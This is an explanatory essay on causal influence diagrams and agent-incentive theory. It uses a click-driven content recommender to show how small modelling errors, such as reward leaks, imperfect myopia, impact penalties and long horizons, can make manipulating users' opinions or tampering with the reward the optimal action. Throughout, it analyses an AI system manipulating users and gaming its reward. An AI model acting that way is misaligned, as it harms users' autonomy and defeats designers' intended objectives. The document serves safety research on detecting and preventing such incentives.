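# Whether small modelling errors can give an AI system an incentive to manipulate or tamper

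## How influence diagrams show that an incentive is present or absent

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that shows what the decision-maker knows, can affect and cares about. Decision analysts devised it to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead draw the task that designers have set a machine-learning system. They use the drawing to predict what a system that is good at the task will do, and in particular to work out which parts of the world it stands to gain from influencing.

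*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses a content recommender as one of its two running examples. An algorithm picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that change the user's opinions and so make clicks easier to get. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Making a user more emotional, for instance, may make them easier to predict, which would earn the recommender more clicks.

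Opinions are a delicate state, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Designers cannot write down the correct opinions for a user and reward the algorithm for producing them. They can try to arrange the task so that the algorithm gains nothing by changing opinions, and then use an influence diagram to prove that they have succeeded. The definitions do not settle whether the proof still protects users when its assumptions are slightly wrong.

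### The diagram and the model behind it

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a cycle. It has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what the agent maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it chooses. Any other arrow marks a direct causal influence. These diagrams are still in use. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

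For the recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The algorithm has some model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions together produce influenced opinions, and clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

The graph has no numbers in it. A structural causal influence model adds them. Each variable other than the decision gets a function that fixes its value from its parents in the graph and from a private background variable, which stands for whatever the diagram leaves out. All the chance in the model sits in a probability distribution over these background variables. So the user's opinion at the end of a session is a function of the posts, the opinion at the start and some noise. The decision has no function until the agent supplies one, and that function is the policy: a rule that picks a decision for each thing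 the agent might observe. With a policy in place, every variable has a definite value for each setting b of the background variables. Expected utility is the average over those settings:

E[U] = Σ P(b) · U(b)

where U is the sum of all the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher average.

We can also use the functions to work out what would have happened under different circumstances. To see what follows if some variable X takes the value x, we replace X's function with x and recompute everything downstream.

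### From wishing for control to having a use for it

The oldest relevant idea is value of control, which goes back to decision analysis in the 1980s. Imagine that the agent could rewrite the function of a variable X as it pleased, replacing it with some g of its own choosing. X has positive value of control if this would raise the best expected utility the agent can reach:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U, with g setting X]

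*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates the value of control with a coin. A player earns one unit for correctly guessing which way up an unseen fair coin has landed, so guessing is worth 0.5 on average. A player who could set the coin would earn 1, so the value of control is the difference, 0.5.

Value of control is too broad a criterion for the recommender. The algorithm would do better if it could decide what opinions users arrive with, so original opinions have value of control, even though no choice of posts can change them. The variables that matter to a designer are those the agent can influence and would benefit from influencing.

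Everitt and colleagues capture this with a nested counterfactual, a what-if placed inside another what-if. Write X(d) for the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Now let the agent follow its usual policy, but force X to the value X(d), and write U(X(d)) for the utility that results. The switch to d then reaches the utility only by way of X, while everything else runs as before. Given what the agent observes, o, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

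E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some alternative decision d. In words: the agent can affect its expected utility by way of X, whichever optimal policy it follows.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the nested counterfactual with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. The nested quantity is the test result of a class that had no online lecture but had the attendance expected with one. For the recommender, it is the number of clicks that the political posts actually shown would get from a user with the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. If that number differs on average from the actual number of clicks, influencing opinions is part of how the algorithm gets clicks. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe the test another way. They give the agent two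 copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it through every other route, and check whether the first copy makes any difference to utility.

An agent can also change something without profiting from the change. For example, a persuasive video may shift the opinion of a user who would have clicked on it anyway. Carey's thesis adds the impact incentive for such cases. Its definition requires a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. An impact incentive on X is present if every optimal policy moves X further than the threshold from its value under the baseline policy, in at least one setting of the background variables. The agent need not gain from the change, so the definition covers both deliberate influence and side effects.

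### What a path in the graph proves

Nobody knows nearly enough to work out these expectations for a real recommender. The diagrams are useful because one kind of conclusion can be drawn from the arrows alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. X may also be the last node on the path, as clicks are.

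A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities that fits its arrows produces that incentive.

For one half of the proof, suppose no such path exists. Then either the decision cannot reach X, so X(d) equals X for every d, or X cannot reach the utility, so forcing X to a new value does not change the utility. In both cases U(X(d)) equals U in every background setting, so the expectations are equal and the incentive is absent. This holds for every set of numbers that fits the graph.

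The other half works by building an example on a graph that does contain a path. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are set to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives an expected utility of 1. If X is instead forced to the value it would have had under the choice 0, the variables after it on the path copy that 0, and utility drops to 0. The expected utilities differ, so the incentive is present.

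A missing path guarantees that there is no incentive, but a path shows only that there could be one, because the functions might transmit no significant effect along it. The constructed example uses the strongest possible link, perfect copying, but the theorem does not distinguish this from a barely detectable link.

The criterion for an impact incentive is looser. X and some utility node must both be downstream of the decision, but X does not have to lead to the utility node.

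### Redesigning the recommender

In the original design the path from posts to influenced opinions to clicks is plain to see. It has two links. Designers can do little about the first, since posts do affect people, as Carey and colleagues point out. So they propose cutting the second. Instead of real clicks, the algorithm earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions no longer lead to the utility, and the incentive to change them is gone. The algorithm keeps its incentive to influence predicted clicks, which is as it should be, because that is what makes it choose posts the user likes. (Carey's thesis has a variant that rewards the clicks the user would have given after seeing inert posts, which leave opinions as they were. Both are cases of a path-specific objective, one that disregards what a decision achieves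 along certain paths.)

Applying the graphical criteria to the main variables of both designs gives the following.

| Variable | Reward | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Real clicks | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | Real clicks | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Influenced opinions | Predicted clicks | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
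| Click-prediction model | Predicted clicks | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The third row shows the limit of the redesign, which removes the algorithm's incentive to change opinions but may not stop them from changing. The posts that score best on predicted clicks may happen to be persuasive. Carey accepts this and adds that the approach works only if the delicate variable is robust to unintentional influence. He leaves open when that condition holds, both for recommenders and for the other systems he considers.

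The last row holds only if the diagram has no arrow from posts to the click-prediction model. If the operators retrain the model on what people click after weeks of using the recommender, then posts shape opinions, opinions shape the model, and the model sets the reward. Everitt and colleagues noted this danger and wrote that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. One remedy they suggest is to train it on posts offered individually. Carey and colleagues raise a further problem with proxies. If another variable is correlated with opinions, an incentive to influence that variable can lead to much the same posts as an incentive to influence opinions would, even though the diagram rules out the latter.

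### A difference of any size counts

An instrumental control incentive is defined by two expectations being unequal (≠), so the size of the difference does not matter.

A toy model from the appendix of *Agent Incentives* makes this easy to see. The decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and utility is W + D. Give W an adjustable weight k, so that

U = D + kW

For any k above −1, the agent does best with D = 1 and gets 1 + k. If W is fixed at the value it would have had under D = 0, the agent gets 1. The difference is k. If k is exactly zero, there is no incentive on W. If k is a millionth, there is one, just as fully as if k were a thousand. A negative k in this range also gives an incentive. At k = −0.5, the agent's influence on W lowers its payoff by half a unit, but the definition still applies because the expectations differ.

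In all of these cases the agent chooses D = 1, just as it would if W did not affect utility. An incentive can therefore be present without changing what the agent does. This seriously limits the concept's usefulness for predicting whether a recommender will manipulate its users.

Definitions of intent come closer to closing this gap. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined intent by the reasons a policy is optimal, and Carey compares several versions. In the version closest to the instrumental control incentive, an agent that prefers its optimal policy to an inferior one intends to influence X only if the optimal policy would do no better than the inferior one when X is fixed at the value the inferior policy would give it. This sets a threshold on size, because the utility gained through X must account for the optimal policy's whole advantage in utility. But Carey also proves that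 intent has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so the arrows alone can't show whether that threshold is met.

Everitt and colleagues write that their results "will not help with subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". They present this as a trade-off for being able to draw firm conclusions without numbers, which is fair. The working group later acknowledged that graphical analysis yields only a binary distinction, and left the degree of an agent's influence to future research. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits one. He suspects this could be settled by adapting an existing proof that connected variables in a causal graph are almost always statistically dependent. If he is right, nearly every path carries some incentive, and the only useful question is how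 large it is.

The strength of these incentives is also hard to measure, because the nested counterfactual combines the posts from one world with the opinions from another, and no experiment can put the same user in both. Carey concludes that estimating it from realistic data will require extra independence assumptions or new definitions.

### Where the assumptions enter

The second limit that Everitt and colleagues state is that one must already know the causal relations. Their toy model shows why data on behaviour cannot supply them. If U = W + D is replaced with U = 2D, W still copies D but no longer has an arrow to the utility. The two models produce identical observations under every policy: W = 0 and U = 0 if D = 0, and W = 1 and U = 2 if D = 1. Yet only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. Someone who drew the second diagram when the first was true would wrongly conclude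 that the agent had no such incentive, and no data on its behaviour would reveal the mistake. Everitt and colleagues answer that the causal relations often follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. That reply is reasonable for the wiring of a reward function but weaker for the effect of posts on a person.

Even when all the physical facts are agreed, whether a diagram shows an incentive can depend on which part of the system is treated as the agent. Carey credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is drawn as one agent that maximises reward, the future state of its environment lies on a path to utility, but if the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate,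 the future state is a side effect that the agent has no incentive to influence. The system itself is the same in both diagrams, and any harmful influence it has on the future may be just as finely tuned to its objective when the diagram shows no incentive.

The causal model is the first assumption that may be slightly false. The designers may have left out an arrow for a weak effect. For example, a click-prediction model may slightly reflect the opinions that earlier posts produced.

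The second is myopia. A myopic agent is trained to maximise only the current step's reward, which means a discount factor γ of 0. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents this way and has an overseer add approval for actions that look useful for the future. It uses the criterion above to prove that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on all of them. The myopic agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval. The proof also assumes that later rewards have no influence at all on the training objective, but in practice they may have a small one.

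The third assumption concerns impact penalties. The designers subtract from the reward λ times a measure of how far the agent has moved some delicate variable from a baseline. This deliberately puts the variable on a path to utility. As Carey observes, the agent then has an instrumental control incentive to keep the variable near the baseline, so the designers cannot argue from a missing path that the incentive is absent. Whether the penalty works depends on the baseline and the measure of distance. If the user's opinions change in a way the measure doesn't register, the agent receives no penalty, and if that change brings in clicks, it still increases the reward.

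## Why a small error changes values smoothly but choices abruptly

Suppose that one of these assumptions is slightly false. Let ε be the size of the error, so that ε = 0 when the assumption holds exactly. The agent picks an action a, and its expected utility is

U(a) = U₀(a) + ε·h(a)

Here U₀(a) is the action's value when the assumption is true, and h(a) is how much the error changes that value per unit of ε. For the recommender, ε could be the weight of actual clicks in a reward that the designers meant to base on predicted clicks alone.

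The error can change how much utility the agent can get and which action gets the most. These two effects can differ enormously in size.

### The best attainable value barely moves

Let M be the largest absolute value of h over all the actions. The proof that the best value moves by at most εM takes two lines:

- No action gains more than εM from the error, so max U ≤ max U₀ + εM.
- The action that was best without the error loses at most εM, so max U ≥ max U₀ − εM.

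This holds for any number of actions, however much they differ. A small modelling error is therefore a small problem if only the agent's utility matters. But a designer worried about manipulation wants to know which action the agent takes, and the bound gives no information about that.

### When tampering becomes the best action

Compare the best honest action with an action that tampers with the reward. (The arithmetic is the same for manipulating a person.) The margin Δ is how much worse tampering is when there is no error:

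Δ = U₀(honest) − U₀(tampering)

The gain G is what tampering earns per unit of error, relative to the honest action:

G = h(tampering) − h(honest)

Subtracting one utility from the other gives

U(tampering) − U(honest) = εG − Δ

so tampering is the better action once εG exceeds Δ.

If Δ and G are both positive, an error smaller than Δ/G creates only a weak incentive, which makes tampering worth more than before but leaves the honest action optimal. An error larger than Δ/G creates a decisive incentive, one that changes which action is optimal. If Δ is zero and G is positive, any positive ε is decisive. With more than two actions, the error may also raise the value of another honest action, which tampering must then beat too, so the threshold can be higher than Δ/G but never lower.

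Designs that remove an incentive tend to produce a margin of exactly zero. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks gets the same reward whatever happens to the user's opinions. Suppose two versions of a post have the same predicted clicks, and so tie, but one has a headline that will make the user angrier. If angry users click more, that version becomes optimal if real clicks affect the reward even slightly.

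Some made-up numbers show what happens when the margin is small but positive. Post A gets a click with probability 0.50 from a user with their original opinions. It leaves those opinions alone, so its actual click rate is also 0.50. Post B suits the user slightly less and would get 0.48 on their original opinions, but it changes their opinions, and its actual click rate is 0.80. The designers intend to reward only the score on original opinions. A share ε of actual clicks leaks in, perhaps because the click-prediction model has learned from users whom earlier posts had already influenced, which is the danger that Everitt and colleagues pointed out. The reward is then

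(1 − ε) × score on original opinions + ε × actual clicks

which comes to 0.50 for A and 0.48 + 0.32ε for B. The margin is 0.02 and the gain is 0.32, so B wins once ε exceeds 0.02/0.32 = 0.0625.

| Leak (ε) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best post | Actual click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | A | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.496 | A | 0.50 |
| 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie | 0.50 or 0.80 |
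| 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.5024 | B | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B | 0.80 |

At a leak of 0.07, switching to B raises the agent's reward only from 0.5000 to 0.5024, less than half a percent. Yet the user sees post B in full, with the same effect on their opinions as if the designers had rewarded only actual clicks. A team that watched only the reward would probably overlook the change. It would be much easier to notice in the actual click rate, which jumps from 0.50 to 0.80.

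### What the maximum theorem guarantees

The general result behind this pattern is Berge's maximum theorem, which the mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) gives a standard statement before extending it. Suppose that utility is a continuous function of the action and the parameter (here ε) taken together. Suppose also that the set of available actions is compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded, and that it varies continuously with the parameter. Then:

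- The best attainable value is a continuous function of the parameter.
- The set of optimal actions is compact and upper semicontinuous.

Upper semicontinuity means roughly that if the optimal actions converge as the error shrinks to zero, their limit is an action that is optimal with no error. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) first proves that the value is continuous, then uses that to prove this property. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a direct argument for reinforcement learning. It starts with a sequence of rewards that converges to the true one and an optimal action for each, and assumes that these actions also converge. Each action does at least as well as any other action under its own reward. Both sides of that inequality change continuously, so it still holds in the limit.

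For a recommender with a fixed list of posts, the theorem implies that a post strictly worse than the best one at ε = 0 cannot be optimal when the error is small enough. There is therefore always some safe range of errors, but the theorem doesn't give its length, which has to be calculated from Δ and G.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an optimal action stays optimal, or even close to an optimal action. In the example, post A alone is optimal below the threshold of 0.0625, both posts are optimal at the threshold, and post B alone is optimal above it. The set of optimal actions can therefore shrink suddenly, and if the honest action is the one that drops out, the agent's behaviour changes completely. The best attainable reward changes without a jump, staying at 0.50 up to the threshold and then rising with a slope of 0.32.

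Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can break any such tie in either direction. The proof takes two actions with equal long-run value, raises the value of one by a tiny amount, and works backwards to find a reward function that produces exactly these values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ) times that amount, where γ is the discount factor, and makes the favoured action the only optimal one. The result doesn't show that a particular modelling error will break the tie in favour of tampering, because that depends on the sign of G.

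Xu expects ties to be common in language models. A reward that only checks the final answer gives the same score to every chain of reasoning that ends correctly, whether the reasoning is sound or made up. Designers can also break such ties on purpose. Xu discusses a training method that subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model's reasoning runs over or under a requested length. Models trained this way learned to control their length. Although the coefficient is small, missing the target by a thousand tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, when a correct answer is worth 1. A small ε is therefore harmless only if εG is also small.

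Some experimental evidence comes from Xu, who trained a 72-billion-parameter model for images and text using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Two runs differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the data also had a large effect. We would expect this if the reward had many near-ties. But random noise in training also makes runs diverge, as Xu acknowledges, and separating the two explanations would require repeated runs with an unchanged reward.

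### How common are thin margins?

In a more optimistic line of work on the same threshold, Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* sought to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the alternative, so it corresponds to Δ. If each estimate is off by at most some amount, the agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is no more than twice that amount.

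How much errors matter therefore depends on how many situations have small gaps. Farahmand assumes that the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, for some constants c and ζ. A large ζ means that near-ties are rare. Under this assumption, the agent's loss from choosing wrongly shrinks at least as fast as the error to the power 1 + ζ. In a test problem with 500 states in a row and γ = 0.95, the loss fell much faster than the error in the value estimates. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) proves a related bound for problems with any finite number of actions, and uses a one-step problem to show that the bound's exponent cannot be improved.

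So if most situations have comfortable margins, most small errors don't change the agent's choice. This is a serious argument against worrying about every faint arrow in a diagram. But these results measure loss in the agent's own utility. The bounds are so favourable because an agent that picks the wrong one of two nearly tied actions loses almost no utility, though the harm to the user may be large. Farahmand's condition also leaves out exact ties, because a wrong choice there loses the agent no utility, but exact ties are the worst case for a user whose opinions are at stake.

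Suppose the recommender serves many users, each with their own version of posts A and B. The gain is 0.32 for everyone, while the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20. A leak of ε changes the agent's choice for users whose margin is below 0.32ε, who make up a fraction 1.6ε of all users (for leaks up to 0.625). At ε = 0.01 that is 1.6% of users, and at ε = 0.07 it is 11.2%. The agent's average benefit from switching posts is 0.256ε², or about 0.0013 at ε = 0.07. This benefit shrinks with the square of the error, but the number of manipulated users shrinks only in proportion to it. The response is smooth across the whole population, although each affected user still gets the full manipulation.

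### Smooth and all-or-nothing choices

So far the agent has had to choose between whole posts. Suppose instead that it can set the amount of manipulation, x, anywhere between 0 and 1. Whether a small error then produces only a small amount of manipulation depends on how the agent's loss from manipulation rises with x.

Let manipulation earn εk per unit, and let each unit cost the agent c. The agent maximises

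εkx − cx = (εk − c)x

This is a straight line in x, so the best choice is x = 0 if εk is less than c and x = 1 if εk is greater. At the threshold ε = c/k, the optimum jumps from no manipulation to as much as possible. Mixing posts A and B in a feed works the same way if each post contributes a fixed amount to the reward. The agent can choose from a continuous range of mixes, but the optimal choice still jumps.

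Now let the cost rise with the square of x. The agent maximises

εkx − (m/2)x²

Setting the derivative εk − mx to zero gives x = εk/m, up to the limit of 1. Below that limit, halving the error halves the manipulation. The agent's benefit at this optimum is (εk)²/2m, which again shrinks faster than the manipulation. A feed might behave this way if each additional persuasive post tires users more than the last.

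The curved cost provides no safe range. Its marginal cost is close to zero for small amounts of manipulation, so any positive error produces some. The straight-line cost prevents all manipulation for errors up to c/k but fails completely beyond that. A cost with both terms, cx + (m/2)x², combines their advantages. The agent does not manipulate until εk exceeds c, after which x grows as (εk − c)/m. Which of these costs an impact penalty imposes depends on how it measures distance.

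Curvature also has to be strong enough to keep the choice from changing abruptly. If k = 1 and m = 0.01, an error of 0.01 already gives x = 1. The choice is continuous in ε, but x goes from 0 to 1 over such a short range that a designer would hardly notice the difference from a jump.

Entropy regularisation also smooths the choice, by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. The optimal policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value (including later bonuses) and α sets the strength of the bonus. Xu proves that this policy changes smoothly with the reward, because if no reward changes by more than r, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most r/(2α(1 − γ)).

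This smoothing removes the jump, but in the recommender the result isn't obviously safer. With α = 0.01, the agent shows B 12% of the time at ε = 0, 50% at the threshold, and 56% at ε = 0.07. With α = 0.1, the probability of B hardly changes, but it starts at 45%. The agent therefore manipulates some users even when the designers' assumption is exactly right. Xu mentions that this kind of smoothing reduces reward. When one of the options is manipulative, users bear some of the loss as well.

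### A long horizon multiplies the error

A recommender that serves someone for months makes many choices, and a small error in the designers' model of each step can add up. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how much such errors can make the same policy's value differ between two models. A policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

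Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as follows. Suppose that the rewards in the two models never differ by more than r. Suppose also that the probabilities of the next state never differ by more than ℓ in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then for any policy and starting state, the two values differ by at most

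r/(1 − γ) + γℓ / (2(1 − γ)²)

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the lemma with the same norm and constant.

Let ε = ℓ/2 be the total variation distance, which is the most the two models can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. The second term becomes γε/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a wrong transition can affect all the reward that follows, and the other because a wrong transition can happen at many steps. A reward error is multiplied by only one such factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.001 per step changes the value by at most 0.1, while a transition error of 0.001 can change it by 9.9, or about ten steps of maximum reward. If 0.001 is the L1 distance instead of the total variation distance, the second figure is 4.95.

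Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the damage when γ is large. It counts a fresh error of ε at every step, as if probability that had already gone astray could go astray again. They instead track how much of the two models' predictions still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t. With no error in the rewards, this gives the exact worst case:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.001 the two bounds compare like this.

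| Discount factor γ | Most a policy can earn | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

A transition error of one in a thousand has no effect when the discount factor γ is 0, which is why myopic agents are appealing. When γ is 0.999, the same error can change a policy's value by half the maximum possible return.

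A recommender that reaches the worst case is easy to construct. Suppose the designers' model assumes a user who never clicks, whatever posts are shown. In reality, each persuasive post has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning the user into someone who clicks on everything from then on. Showing persuasive posts is worth nothing under the model, but at γ = 0.99 its true value is 9.0. The long horizon raises the gain G to about 9,000 per unit of error, so honest behaviour remains optimal only if its margin is more than nine steps of maximum reward.

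If the error can also lower the value of the honest policy, the margin may need to be larger, but a margin above twice the bound is always enough because each policy's value can move by at most the bound. Lobel and Parr find the same factor of two when they ask how much an agent can lose by learning its policy in an inaccurate model.

These are worst cases, and most errors will have much smaller effects. Many will involve parts of the world that have little to do with reward, or will partly cancel out over time. But training in the real environment favours the policies that earn the most reward, including any that happen to benefit from something the designers' model got wrong, so an error that would be harmless under an average policy may be harmful under an optimal one.

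### Margin, gain and the shape of the choice

For any design, then, it is worth asking how large the margin and the gain are, and whether the choice is smooth or all-or-nothing. The arrows of an influence diagram don't show these things, but designers can try to estimate them.

The margin is the reward that an agent would lose by tampering if the designers' assumption were exactly true. Designers could estimate it by training one agent to do the task honestly and another to tamper, and scoring both with the intended reward. If the scores are equal, the agent has no incentive to tamper only because the two options are tied, and the design needs to make tampering lose some reward so that a small error doesn't create an incentive.

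Designers can estimate the gain by making the error large on purpose. In the recommender, they could score both posts on actual clicks alone, which is the case ε = 1. Post B's advantage then rises from −0.02 to 0.30, so the gain is 0.32. This estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to ε. The test also has to cover the whole period over which the agent earns reward, because a one-session test would miss gains that build up over months.

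If the agent can manipulate a little, and each further increase has a greater downside for it than the last, manipulation may grow gradually once the error passes the threshold, and monitoring can catch it early. Otherwise, the system can behave perfectly at one level of error and manipulate fully at a slightly higher one, so good behaviour in testing is weak evidence about how close the threshold is.

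Decision analysts can already compute the range of a parameter over which the current best decision stays best. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) shows how to do this for an influence diagram with numbers attached. For the recommender, the range is a leak of 0 to 0.0625. The designers would still have to find out how large the leak in their system is.

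## Missing, weak and imaginary causal links

The recommender's leak is a causal link that its designers thought they had cut. The agent can also be wrong about links. It may not have discovered that persuasive posts raise its reward, or it may act as if they do when they don't. (Here, saying that an agent believes in a link means only that its choices treat the link as real.) In all these cases, the graphical criterion can mislead designers about what the agent will do.

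### Who is wrong about the link

Suppose the designers' causal diagram has no arrow from influenced opinions to the click-prediction model, although the operators retrain that model on users the recommender has already influenced. The criterion then rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions in the diagram. But the agent learns from the rewards it actually gets, and if the omitted effect is large enough for persuasive posts to earn more, training will favour them.

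Suppose the designers include the link but the agent hasn't learned it. The criterion correctly implies that an incentive is possible, because the definition concerns optimal policies, and an optimal policy might use the link. The agent keeps showing the honest post, but it may stop after more training, or after it tries a persuasive post at random and gets an unusually good reward.

The agent may also believe in a causal link that doesn't exist. Suppose users click half the time, whether a headline is angry or calm, but the agent expects only 40% of them to click on a calm one. It then shows everyone angry headlines. This makes the users angry, even though the criterion correctly rules out an incentive to do so in the true graph, where their anger doesn't get the agent more clicks.

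Such a belief can last indefinitely. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies decision-makers who hold wrong causal models and update them on feedback. It defines a steady state as one in which the feedback from the action that looks best matches the agent's beliefs, so the agent has no reason to revise them. In this case, the agent sees the 50% click rate it expected from angry headlines and never finds out what calm ones would get. A missing link can survive in the same way. An agent that expects post B to earn 0.48 will show post A, get the 0.50 it expected and keep showing A. In the paper's model, though, an agent also values what it could learn from an action, because that helps with later choices. A recommender with a long horizon therefore has more reason to try post B than a short-sighted one.

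If the agent tried a few calm headlines, it would learn that the link is imaginary, but it would then be indifferent between calm and angry headlines. If calm headlines really earned 0.52, the agent would earn 0.02 less per post because of its false belief, and an agent that explored enough would learn to avoid angry headlines. A margin therefore also protects users against this error.

The table assumes that the designers' diagram is correct except in the first row.

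| What is wrong | Incentive according to the designers' diagram | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The diagram omits a real link | Ruled out | Manipulates if the gain outweighs the margin |
| The agent hasn't learned a real link | Possible | Behaves honestly until it learns the link |
| The agent believes in an imaginary link | Ruled out | Attempts manipulation that earns it nothing but may still harm users |

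### Wrong numbers and missing arrows

If the causal graph is correct and has no path through opinions to the reward, wrong numbers can't create an incentive to manipulate opinions. This holds even if the designers think that anger raises click rates by 5 points when it raises them by 30.

A missing arrow can create an incentive only if it completes a path from the decision to the utility. Leaving out the effect of the weather on users' moods creates no incentive, because posts don't change the weather. The arrow from influenced opinions to the click-prediction model does complete such a path.

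The distinction between numerical and structural errors is not sharp, because leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram amounts to claiming that some number is exactly zero. In the recommender's reward, the arrow from influenced opinions disappears only when the leak ε is zero. If the designers estimate ε at 0.001 and round it down, they turn a tiny numerical error into a structural one. The number can also change after they have drawn the diagram. A click-prediction model may have no link to influenced opinions at launch and acquire one the first time the operators retrain it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to express relationships that change over time in causal diagrams.

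Once a path exists, wrong numbers matter too, and the criterion does not detect them. If post B would actually get 0.495 on users' original opinions instead of 0.48, the leak at which it becomes optimal falls from 0.0625 to about 0.016, but the diagram stays the same.

### If every faint influence gets an arrow

A cautious designer might respond by drawing every arrow that could exist, but the criterion would then flag everything downstream of the posts. Posts affect users' moods, what they tell their friends, how long they stay on the site and whose clicks end up in the training data. All of these could slightly affect later rewards, and it would be surprising if any of the effects were exactly zero.

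It then can't help designers choose between designs. Influenced opinions would get the same flag whether actual clicks make up the whole reward, as in the original recommender, or 1% of it, as in a redesigned one. The redesign may have removed nearly all of the danger, but designers would have to measure the strength of the incentive to find out.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the effect a decision has on an outcome through a third variable. For post B, the size of this effect is the reward B gets from users whose opinions it has changed, minus the reward it would get if their opinions had stayed the same. With the numbers used earlier, that is 0.32ε.

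At a leak of 0.05 the effect is 0.016, and at 0.07 it is 0.0224. These effects are similar, but the margin of 0.02 lies between them, so the agent shows post A in one case and post B in the other. Designers can therefore use a measure of strength to predict what the agent will do only if they compare it with the margin.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Designers might hope that a link too weak for them to notice is also too weak for the agent to notice. Some recent theorems are relevant to this hope because they relate an agent's performance to the accuracy of the causal model it must have learned.

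Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must make a good decision after someone has changed its environment. The changes are interventions that reset the values of variables, or random mixtures of such interventions. The agent is told which change has happened and can't retrain. They assume that no single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about its surroundings. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, the whole causal graph upstream of its utility, including the probabilities, can be deduced from its choices. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases with probability zero under any smooth distribution over environments.

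The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan give a small example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, retold here with a coin. The agent earns 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden coin has landed. When a certain switch is off, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the agent should guess heads. Now suppose the switch is off with probability q, and otherwise someone places the coin tails up. A guess of heads is right with probability 0.7q and a guess of tails with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, where an optimal agent changes its guess. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees where the agent changes its guess can calculate the 70%. The same method with the switch on gives a 10% chance of heads, which shows that the switch affects the coin.

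Real agents make mistakes, and their regret is the expected utility they lose compared with an optimal policy. If an agent's regret can be up to 0.05, it can switch its guess at any q between about 0.68 and 0.75, so the observer may infer a chance of heads anywhere from 67% to 74%. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can achieve regret proportional to the model's error.

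The recovered graph may leave out weak links. Suppose the switch only lowers the chance of heads from 70% to 69%. By Richens and Everitt's bounds, the observer can be sure of detecting this link only if the agent's regret is below about 0.0036.

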